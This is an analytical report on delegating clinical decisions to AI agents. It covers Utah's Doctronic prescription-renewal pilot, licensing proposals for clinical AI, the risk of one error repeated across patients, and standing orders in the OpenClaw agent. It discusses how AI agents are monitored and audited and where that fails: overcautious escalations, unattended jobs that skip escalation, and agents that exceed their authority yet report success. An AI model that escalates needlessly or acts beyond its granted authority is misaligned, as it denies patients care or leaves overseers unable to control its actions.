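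A case can reach a physician in three ways. The AI system must escalate any case that is complex, contains conflicting information or shows signs of a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a human review at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong. The pharmacist's check is valuable because pharmacists work outside the company and may know the patient.

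### The three phases of review

The agreement moves from per-action approval to authorization by class in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the agent sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterward, much as a hospital physician signs a standing order after a nurse has acted. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must also analyze escalated cases every quarter and the whole system's performance every year. (How many errors a sample of that size would catch depends on how common they are.)

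Requiring the agent to work under supervision before it works alone is a sensible way to introduce a delegate without a license. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the agent, how often the agent approves renewals and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it doesn't specify what results would be good enough. The only written condition for leaving Phase One is reaching 250 patients, although the Office could step in.

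Later descriptions differ from the agreement and from one another. In April 2026 the two agencies wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before Phase Two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase Two as a check of 10% of cases rather than all of them. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random sampling of about 10%. If those accounts are right, the plan no longer includes the full review of the next 1,000 patients, which would have provided the most useful evidence about how the agent performs when nobody checks first.

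The Office's FAQ confirms part of the change. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the Office must approve the move. The FAQ does not say how many cases physicians will review afterward.

Counting by group fixes a weakness in the original rule, under which Doctronic could have reached 250 patients mostly by renewing cholesterol and blood pressure drugs, and then started issuing blood thinners without prior review. If the new groups match the formulary's nine drug classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the agent can renew the whole formulary unsupervised. Counting prescriptions instead of patients is slightly weaker, because 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third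 drug.

The phases also depend on the agent staying the same. In its protocol, Doctronic promises regular updates to its safety settings and "feedback loops" that feed clinical outcomes into training. An AI agent may behave differently after retraining, whereas a physician who trusts a nurse after a year of good work is still dealing with the same nurse. Nothing in the agreement requires Doctronic to repeat Phase One after an update.

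### Reports and termination

Each month, Doctronic must report how many renewals the agent accepted and denied, how many of these decisions physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the agent. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients it learns about, and include excerpts from a random sample of cases. The reports may miss some harm, since a patient who goes to an emergency room with a bad reaction may never tell Doctronic.

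These reports come from Doctronic, the company that the state is supervising. The agreement doesn't provide for an outside auditor, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that state law requires the Office to audit participants. After about three months, the Office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its agent and physicians disagreed as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found potential weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system could exploit, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

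Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic loses its protection as soon as it receives notice. If the company breaks its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The Office can also amend the protocol in writing, so it can withdraw a single drug without ending the program.

The agreement has no plan for patients who are relying on the service when it ends. Someone with no regular physician who has renewed a heart drug through Doctronic for six months might have 30 days of pills left. A vaccine clinic can close without this problem because its patients do not need another dose next month.

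### The first five months

In May 2026, the Office published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician reviewing those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed that 9%. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases.

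The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

Out of every 100 requests, the agent recommended about 72 renewals and escalated 28. About two of the recommended renewals satisfied neither physician, and about nine of the escalated requests could probably have gone ahead. This is encouraging for a new system because most of its mistakes were delays, not renewals recommended too readily.

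The evidence is still weak. The sample was small, and the physicians who judged the agent worked for Doctronic. They relied on the information the agent had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it skipped an important question or the patient left something out. Their agreement also doesn't show that patients did well on the renewed drugs.

The 97% figure is particularly generous because second physicians saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the approved cases, they might have objected to some. They overruled about two-thirds of the first physicians' requests for more information, which suggests that physicians disagree about how much they need to know before renewing a drug.

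The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. That would be a good standard to meet, but the slides give no figures to support the claim. The agent was also compared with physicians who had only its notes, not with a patient's own doctor.

There was little evidence from before the launch either. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that the company's founders co-wrote. Urgent care usually involves treating a new complaint, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

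Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. The Office wants fewer of these escalations eventually but said it was in no hurry. Its patience makes sense, because a less cautious agent would help the nine patients in 100 whom it escalated unnecessarily but might also approve renewals for some of the 19 whom it was right to escalate. Physicians would need to review the retuned agent again to find out.

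Nobody has yet measured the program's benefits. Doctronic argues that easier renewals will help people keep taking their drugs, and the Office has heard favorable comments about round-the-clock access and service in several languages. But the Office put off measuring most outcomes until later phases, so it does not know whether patients who use the service miss fewer doses.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for suspension

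On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They said patients who keep renewing without this may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

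The Office and the Division refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had vetted the proposal before launch, and the Office had explained the safeguards to the board in March. The agencies also reminded the board that its role is advisory and suggested that it had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

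The agencies had the better argument about suspension, because stopping the program while physicians still approve each renewal would protect few patients and would prevent the state from learning much about the agent. But the board was chiefly worried about renewals without a physician, and safe results with physician approval cannot show whether renewals would be safe without it.

The board was also right about the process. A US hospital needs its clinical leaders' approval before it can use even one standing order. Utah's agreement involved a larger change, yet the board responsible for the state's physicians had no formal part in approving it. The protocol provided for sharing performance results with the board, so the parties evidently knew its opinion would matter.

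The Office and the board now have a joint working group that discusses proposals before approval, though the board still has no power to stop a program. New applications must also go to outside evaluators. The Office asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals, along with some ideas for regulating clinical AI in the longer term.

### Who pays if the agent makes a mistake

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, raised another problem with the agreement in a March 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum. According to Stanford Law School's summary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the agreement leaves unclear who is accountable for errors, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. The agreement does not take away a patient's right to sue, but it also did not stop Doctronic from limiting that right in its own contract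 with patients.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms denied any liability for malpractice, denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Dinsmore reports a charge of $4 per renewal, so the cap would normally be $200. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the program from the other two. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgment and should face the same liability as others who do.

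Disclaimers aside, courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI agent is responsible in the way that a prescribing doctor is, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet," Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. The Office now requires companies in the program to carry such insurance or insure themselves, which makes it more likely that money would be available to compensate an injured patient.

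Mello also warned about "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at first. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Adding them would require the state's written approval. A change to the underlying model could affect patients just as much and might attract less attention.

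Her last concern was that patients would lose a reason to see a doctor. Physicians often use an expiring prescription to bring in a patient who is due for other care, such as a cancer screening. An agent can remove that reason for a visit even when it renews the drug correctly. The state now lists Mello as a member of its Healthcare AI Advisory Group.

### The May 2026 memorandum

The Office's memorandum of May 6 addressed whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's electronic health record before renewing a prescription. A record from the patient's doctor may contain blood pressure readings, laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes about why a drug was stopped. Surescripts mostly shows which prescriptions a pharmacy filled.

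The Office considered three policies: requiring Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a free telehealth visit, requiring it to recommend these options but letting patients decline both, and making no change. The Office favored the second, with Doctronic recording why patients declined. The first would burden people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and have the most to gain from the service.

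The Office defended renewals without full records by comparing them to pharmacists' emergency refills. In Utah, a pharmacist who has a patient's prescription on file may refill a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization, supplying either 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. Most states have a similar rule. The law therefore already lets pharmacists renew drugs for a whole class of patients based on dispensing records.

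The Office acknowledged that pharmacists' emergency refills do not show that Doctronic's renewals are equally safe. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, may remember them, and has a history of their prescriptions at that pharmacy. Emergency refills in most states are also meant for when the prescriber can't be reached, whereas Doctronic offers its service as a regular way to renew drugs for chronic conditions, for which a long medical record is most informative. The Office's other comparison, with busy clinics where a covering doctor approves refills after little review, is more apt. If many human renewals get less scrutiny than the board's letter assumed, the agent should be compared with ordinary practice rather than ideal practice.

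The Office's argument about access supports optional records better than its argument about safety. On safety, it argued that a record would add only modest protection because the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the formulary includes metformin and chlorthalidone, and the same memorandum lists kidney tests among the results that matter for patients on metformin and recommends a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone.

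The Office then proposed tighter rules for several drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticized.

| Drugs | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) | Remove it, along with other drugs of its type |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (which reduce clotting) | Ask about bleeding, signs of stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate after any "yes"; limit the first fill to 30 days; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and physician review twice a year |
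| Prednisone and methylprednisolone (steroids) | Bar automatic renewal of short, tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at 60 days and every quarter after that |
| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic) | Require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

These proposals are much closer to a good standing order than the original protocol is, because they specify which answers the agent must escalate and which records an auditor should find on file. The required visits would also restore some of the contact with physicians that Mello feared patients would lose.

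But the Office wrote most of the rules for the drugs that critics had named, and didn't extend them to similar drugs. The formulary also includes ticagrelor, which reduces clotting in much the same way as clopidogrel and can also cause serious bleeding, and the diuretics furosemide and torsemide, which can disturb the body's salts as chlorthalidone can. A rule for all drugs with a given risk would have covered these without critics having to name each one.

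The Office's FAQ confirms that Doctronic's formulary no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a barbiturate used in a combination headache drug. The FAQ does not list the screening questions, blood tests or physician visits among the changes to the contract. The state's slides mention improved requirements for health records, clearer terms on liability and a "clarification of process on certain drugs", but do not give the new wording.

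### Where the program stands

Doctronic was still in Phase One in mid-2026, about seven months after the program began. The Office has since published new conditions for leaving Phase One but has not reported that any group of drugs has met them. So far, the public evidence therefore covers the agent's renewal recommendations to physicians, but not its performance when it issues renewals alone.

The agreement's 12-month term ran out in late October 2026. Doctronic could request an extension of up to 12 months at least 30 days before the term ended. The Office's FAQ says that continuation requires a decision by the Office and is not automatic, but it does not announce an extension. On October 9, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's programs, which suggests the service had not shut down by then but does not establish that the state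 extended the agreement. If the state did not extend it, the Division's promise not to enforce the law has expired.

The results of the outside evaluation are also unknown. The Office started an independent review of Doctronic's data in the first half of the year, which addresses Mello's complaint that none was planned, but it has not reported any findings in its FAQ or slides. For now, the 91% and 97% figures are based on the judgment of the company's own physicians.

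Utah has meanwhile approved more programs. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and the state added three more programs in October 2026 (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will provide care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and prescribe a treatment. Nolla's program is the first in Utah to let an AI start a patient on a drug, and its prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). All three October programs could eventually operate without a human reviewing each case (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

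Starting treatment is riskier than renewing it because no clinician has already judged the drug suitable for the patient. Utah compensated by authorizing only a very narrow class of actions. Nolla's agent may prescribe only low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. Most of these limits depend on facts that an auditor could check, unlike Doctronic's "safety thresholds".

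The newer programs also have pass marks. The table compares Doctronic's original agreement with the rules for Legion, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes them, and the rules for Nolla, as the Office describes them.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew any of 192 drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe skin treatments |
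| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two independent physicians |
| Agreement needed to advance | None stated | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed exclusions |
| Next stage | Review of all decisions for 1,000 patients | Review of 1,000 cases, with 99% agreement | Weekly review after issue |
| Final stage | Monthly sample of 5–10% | Continued sampling, with audits after incidents | Monthly sample of at least 10% |

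Doctronic's early results would meet some of these standards and fail others. Both its 91% and its 97% would fall short of Legion's standard, and whether it met Nolla's would depend on which figure the state used. The comparison is rough because the programs may count agreement differently, but it shows why a state's agreement with a company should define the measure as well as the pass mark. The test is easier if the company can count a second physician's approval.

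Nolla's contract fixes other gaps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its AI, requires it to submit its terms for review before launch, and provides for auditors vetted by the state. Its 12 months begin when the service becomes available to customers, whereas Doctronic's began at signing, over two months before the state announced the program.

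The new rules also provide a faster way to withdraw authority. Nolla and Expect Fitness must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report immediately suspends the agent's power to act alone and returns every case to a physician. Officials can then investigate before deciding whether to end the program, while patients can still get treatment.

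## Proposals to supervise or license clinical AI as a practitioner

Utah's agreement with Doctronic is temporary and covers one company. Several proposals would create permanent rules for clinical AI by adapting those for nurses and physicians.

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, based their proposal on how states regulate nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs. Massachusetts lets them practice independently, Arkansas requires a collaborative agreement with a physician, and Florida requires a physician to supervise them under a written protocol. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA assign each AI product to one of three matching levels when it reviews the product.

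Others would give clinical AI a license. Bressman, Shachar and Stern proposed licensing generative AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the idea for agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. The Cicero Institute, a policy organization in Austin, Texas, has written a model licensing bill for states, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators, opens with the same text.

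| Proposal | Who grants authority | Evidence required | Who supervises | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrell and colleagues | The FDA sets the level; physicians sign a protocol at two of the three levels | More evidence for less supervision | Physicians at the clinic, except for the lowest-risk products | Unsettled |
| Bressman and colleagues | Preferably a federal digital licensing board | Examinations, then a supervised "residency" | Clinicians, health systems and licensing boards | Clinician and institution for restricted or high-risk uses; developer as autonomy grows |
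| Bergman and colleagues | A new federal office | Examination scores at or above the human median, then supervised use | The institution that deploys the AI | Bergman stresses the institution's responsibility but gives no rule on damages |
| Cicero Institute | A state licensing director | Performance at least equal to human benchmarks, normally after two provisional years | The company's medical director and the state | The company, through insurance and a bond |

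Utah is considering four long-term options of its own, which the State of Utah outlined briefly in its slides for the Medical Licensing Board:

- **Collaborative practice:** the AI works with a physician who oversees it.
- **Physician licensure:** the FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing enforces the rules afterward.
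- **Clinical trials:** the AI's authority rests on evidence from structured, monitored trials.
- **Lifecycle management:** regulators watch for harm, bias and declining performance for as long as the AI is in use.

These options overlap, since a state could hardly license an AI system without trials or stop monitoring it after licensing. The main choice is whether a particular physician must stay responsible for the agent, as under a pharmacist's collaborative agreement. The slides list liability as a separate topic for study and give no rule on who would pay for harm.

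### What an AI system would have to prove

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. General-purpose systems are harder to review this way. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in its summary of Bressman's proposal that one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and others may add plug-ins, with no clear rule about which of them is accountable. Monitoring after clearance is also weak. Morrell and colleagues cite an FDA estimate that only 0.5% of medical device incidents are reported to the agency.

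They would therefore have physicians monitor the software in use. Under a collaborative protocol, the clinic's own physicians would decide which functions to switch on and how much to review. These physicians would work in the relevant specialty and be trained to oversee the product. They might let the software treat uncomplicated high blood pressure alone but be more involved when a patient has recently had a heart attack. For software that prescribes antibiotics for ear infections, a physician might check every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. Under a supervisory protocol, a physician would have to review every decision before it took effect.

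Bergman described a more demanding sequence to Penn LDI, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI system would first have to match or beat the median score of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and meet the same standard on any relevant specialty examinations. It would then have to see a set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing its cases, before receiving a license. The license would cover a defined scope at that clinic and be renewable every year or two. The system might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

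Examination scores are weak evidence of how a system will perform with patients. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) cites a randomized study in which language models answered correctly 94.9% of the time when researchers tested them alone. Members of the public who used the same models identified the correct medical condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses, no better than people who used other resources of their choice. Newer models may do better, but an examination would still miss this problem because its questions supply the relevant facts. Bergman's supervised period at the clinic would expose it, so regulators should give that period more weight than the scores.

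The Cicero bill gives the state 90 days to decide on a complete license application, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company can swear that it meets the requirements and get a provisional license to treat patients for up to 90 days. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a missed deadline doesn't show that a system is safe.

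During the provisional stage, the state can cap the number of patients, restrict the AI to certain areas or conditions, and require physicians to review its first cases. But the bill exempts several groups of physician-referred patients, including people with multiple chronic conditions, from the limits on numbers and location. These patients are among those a mistake could harm most.

The proposals also differ on whether the federal government or the states should authorize clinical AI. Bergman wants Congress to make federal certification binding on the states, which would still regulate supervision and scope of practice. The Cicero Institute treats clinical AI as a professional service instead of a device because states, not the FDA, regulate the practice of medicine. Its bill would also stop other state licensing boards from restricting a licensed AI service. At least 47 states are considering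 more than 250 bills on clinical AI, according to STAT News (2026), so a company that operates nationally could face dozens of different rules.

### Medical directors and compensation

The Cicero bill requires a company whose AI acts on its own, with or without supervision, to appoint a physician as medical director. The director must oversee safety protocols, escalation and quality, but the appointment alone does not make the director liable for what the AI does. The bill also sets no minimum number of cases for the director to review. A state adopting the bill should set one, because the spa in Wortham also had a medical director, and that did not ensure oversight.

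Under Bressman's proposal, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable when the AI has a restricted license or performs higher-risk functions. Developers become liable as the AI gains autonomy. Holding the clinician liable is partly sensible, because a clinician who must approve a decision can also stop it. But a clinician cannot inspect a model for hidden faults, and this division could spare developers from paying for their own mistakes in the riskiest uses. Existing American Medical Association (AMA) policy, reprinted in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), places liability on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent harm. Under that policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI are responsible for system failures and misdiagnoses and should carry insurance.

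Companies under the Cicero bill would need malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. The bill would also let a state cap the damages patients can recover for harms such as pain and suffering, except in cases such as gross negligence. The cap would apply during the provisional stage, when regulators know least about the AI.

### The American Medical Association's position

In March 2026 the physician Roxanne Tyroch submitted a resolution to the AMA's section for private practice physicians, citing Doctronic and an earlier version of the Cicero bill. It called on the AMA to draft two model laws. One would declare that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and the other would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

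A resolution with the same title went to the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, in June. *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (AMA, 2026) grouped it with two similar resolutions and recommended adopting a substitute for all three. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes the policy that delegates adopted, which is probably that substitute. The policy commits the AMA to seek laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous tools to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and to have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. Delegates also ordered a study of licensing.

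The adopted policy is milder than Tyroch's resolution. An AI agent that renews prescriptions under a collaborative protocol could satisfy it if the patient's own physician directed the agent. Bergman's rural clinic probably could not, because AI would replace missing physicians there.

The AMA has since taken a firmer line on licenses, announcing a new policy in November under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Refusing AI a physician's license would not by itself rule out a separate type of license, such as the one in the Cicero bill. The AMA also has not entirely rejected clinical authority for AI. A framework it released in October holds that AI agents must earn such authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review.

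Some of the AMA's opposition reflects a broader belief that physicians should lead care. At the same June meeting, the AMA kept a policy against letting nurse practitioners in the veterans' health system practice unsupervised. Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that independent practice by nurse practitioners increased access to care without lowering its quality. This suggests the AMA may be too cautious about nurse practitioners, but the review isn't evidence about AI. States loosened their rules for nurse practitioners as evidence about them accumulated, and a similar case for AI systems needs separate evidence.

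### Earned delegation

Mourão and Juliasse would let a language model influence care only when three conditions are all met. First, there must be evidence from the setting where staff will use the model, and stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. Second, clinicians must have the time and authority to question and overrule the model, even if it has performed well in tests. Third, the vendor, the hospital and the clinical department must agree in advance who is responsible for each foreseeable failure.

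Mourão and Juliasse call this "earned delegation". They would authorize the whole arrangement, including the staff and the workflow, whereas a license would attach to an AI system or the company behind it. A model authorized at one hospital would therefore not automatically be authorized at another. Bergman's license for a single clinic is close to this approach.

Mourão and Juliasse's example is a hospital chatbot that advises how urgently adults with new symptoms need care. A clinician must confirm each decision. The hospital tracks how long clinicians take and how often they overrule the chatbot, because near-total agreement may mean they have stopped checking. If the chatbot underestimates urgency too often for two months in a row, or makes a single sufficiently serious miss, the hospital suspends it. These triggers are more exact than anything in Utah's agreement with Doctronic. But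 no hospital has yet tested the approach, and they have not estimated its cost, which could be high for a small clinic.

### How an AI system differs from a nurse

A nurse who harms patients through recklessness can lose a license and a livelihood, which is a strong reason to refuse an improper instruction. An AI system has no livelihood to lose, but under the Cicero bill the company holds the license, so the threat of losing it falls on people who can change the product. However, the company also earns more when its agent handles more cases, whereas a salaried nurse gains little by treating someone who should see a physician. Under the proposal by Morrell and colleagues, the physician would also have something to lose, because the regulator could revoke the physician's authority to oversee AI as well as the protocol.

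Training is a bigger difference, because nurses rely on it wherever a protocol such as the Massachusetts flu order gives no instructions. When Morrell and colleagues adapted nurse practitioner rules to clinical AI, they left out the training and licensure requirements and relied on the FDA's review instead.

One argument for licensing clinical AI is that general-purpose models have broad medical knowledge, unlike older software built for a single task. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, observe that these models can err much as people do, through gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgment, and licensing already deals with such mistakes. They also doubt whether medical boards have, or could develop, the expertise to judge AI.

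The reply is fair about knowledge, but a delegate must also recognize when a case is outside the protocol and stop. Examiners could test this by giving an agent cases that its protocol was not written to cover. For example, a patient renewing a cholesterol drug might mention in passing that one leg has been swollen since a long flight. The protocol may have no question about blood clots, but a good nurse would not simply approve the refill.

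### The same error in every case

Nurses' mistakes are also partly independent of one another. Suppose that 100 nurses each see 100 patients who need a certain warning about a drug, and each nurse has a 5% chance of having misunderstood the rule. On average, 500 of the 10,000 patients will miss the warning, and the number will usually be between 100 and 900. If one AI system with the same 5% chance of error sees all 10,000 patients, the average is still 500, but there is a 95% chance that nobody misses the warning and a 5% chance that everybody does. With $n$ independent nurses, the standard deviation of the total is smaller than with a single system by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 here.

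Real cases are less extreme. Nurses share training and written orders, so a wrong dose in a statewide order could mislead all of them, and Aurora's paramedics may have learned the same dosing shortcut. Rittenberg and colleagues point out that generative models are probabilistic, so a model with a faulty understanding may still answer some patients correctly. Neither Morrell and colleagues nor Mourão and Juliasse give a figure for how often clinical AI repeats an error across patients. Morrell and colleagues note that software can treat many patients in many places at once, but they count this only as a benefit.

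Shared errors also make some forms of review much less useful. If an agent is wrong in 5% of cases and a physician reviewer misses one in ten of its errors, 0.5% of patients receive a wrong decision. If the reviewer is a second copy of the same model with the same misunderstanding, the figure could stay close to 5%. A different model might help, but only if it makes different errors, which someone would have to measure.

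Insurance designed for one clinician may also fall short. The Cicero bill gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable coverage. If one faulty rule injured 300 people, $3 million would provide $10,000 each. But the bill directs companies to consider the number of patients, so a regulator could and should demand much more.

The best protection against a repeated error is to limit how many patients it can affect before someone notices. A state or clinic could cap the number of cases until reviewers have checked a sample, then raise the cap in steps. That is a good reason to keep the Cicero bill's patient caps and remove their exemptions.

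### Complete logs and instant corrections

Software can also record every question, answer and decision, whereas a nurse's notes leave much out. If a reviewer finds one instance of a recurring error, the clinic can search the logs for the other affected patients and call them. Suppose a physician reviews a random tenth of an agent's prescriptions and would recognize a certain error on sight. If the error has affected 20 patients, the chance that at least one is in the sample is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. With only five affected patients the chance falls to 41%, so rare but dangerous errors need targeted checks as well as random ones.

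The logs must include enough to explain the decision. The Cicero bill requires companies to keep each version of their system for two years so that investigators can replay what happened to a patient. But it exempts components that the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. If that model made the decision, investigators might be able to read its output but not rerun the same version. A state could fix this by requiring companies to use model versions that the supplier agrees to preserve.

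A company can also correct its software everywhere at once, while retraining 100 nurses might take weeks. This is an advantage when the error is dangerous and the correction is simple, such as blocking renewals of one drug. Most corrections to a model's judgment are riskier because changing how it handles one problem can affect how it handles others, whereas a nurse who learns a new rule about kidney tests does not usually forget an old one about allergies.

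The proposals treat such changes differently. Under Bressman's plan, developers would rerun the tests every year, which could leave a new fault undetected for months. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA review the product again only if a change went beyond the developer's approved plan and gave the product a new intended use. An update that made an agent worse at its existing tasks could therefore avoid review. Unless an error needs an urgent fix, the company should first release the corrected version to a small share of patients, with physicians checking its decisions, so that a bad correction does not reach everyone at once.

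## Standing orders in OpenClaw, a personal AI agent

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can write it a standing order without a license or approval from a regulator or anyone else. OpenClaw is open-source, and owners run it on their own computers and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read their email, run commands and edit files. By June 2026 about 377,000 people had starred the project's code repository, according to the Openclaw Newsletter (2026).

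A standing order here is a passage of ordinary text in a file. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes it as a grant of "permanent operating authority" for a task such as a weekly report, so that the owner no longer has to ask for each one. An order has four parts:

- scope: what the agent may do
- triggers: the time, event or condition that starts the work
- approval gates: the actions that need the owner's approval first
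- escalation rules: when the agent must stop and ask for help

A sample order for household or business finances lets the agent sort transactions and write reports, but the owner must approve its recommendations. The agent must immediately alert the owner to any single item over $500 and ask about any transaction it can't recognize. The $500 rule is as easy to check as the metformin rule at the Washington refill center.

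In another sample order, for social media, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, and after that the agent has "standing approval". Utah's agreement with Doctronic also starts with individual review, but for a number of cases rather than days. Under the OpenClaw order, an agent whose posts the owner kept rejecting would still gain that approval on day 31 unless the owner rewrote the order.

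The sample orders have no expiry date. OpenClaw advises owners to start with narrow authority, read the agent's logs every week and update their orders as their needs change. An order stays in force even if the owner does none of this.

### How an order reaches the model

Owners normally put standing orders in AGENTS.md, a file of operating instructions. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the software copies this file and a few others into the system prompt at the start of a session. The system prompt is the background text that a language model receives along with the user's messages. The model then processes the order in the same way as the rest of its input.

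The copy may be incomplete because, by default, the software cuts each file at 20,000 characters and their combined text at 60,000, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*. It also adds a notice telling the model to open the originals. Owners can move long orders to a separate file and mention it in AGENTS.md, but the software doesn't load the separate file automatically, so the model sees those orders only if it opens the file.

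A standing order describes what the agent is authorized to do, and a scheduler starts recurring work at set times. In one documented example, the scheduler wakes the agent at 8 a.m. every weekday with the message "Execute daily inbox triage per standing orders", followed by a short summary of the task. The scheduler ends the run if it reaches a time limit, five minutes in this example.

This arrangement has two weak points. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* lists an option that starts a job without loading the workspace files. This saves space, but the model is then told to follow orders it hasn't read. Also, many scheduled jobs run "unattended", meaning the software tells the agent that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything and that its final reply should be finished work, not a question. A job's own instructions can override this, but it is unclear whether an escalation rule in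 AGENTS.md counts as part of those instructions. An owner who wants the agent to ask about unfamiliar transactions should therefore repeat that rule in the job's message.

### Execute, verify, report

OpenClaw recommends that every task under a standing order follow the same routine. The agent does the work, confirms the result (for example, that the file exists or the message arrived), and tells the owner what it did and what it checked. If the work fails, the agent retries with a different approach. After three attempts at most, it must stop and escalate.

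The routine addresses AI agents' common fault of replying "I'll do that" and then doing nothing. It is less useful against an agent that exceeds its authority, because it checks whether the task succeeded, not whether the order allowed it. For example, an agent that deleted the wrong folder could truthfully report that it had verified the deletion.

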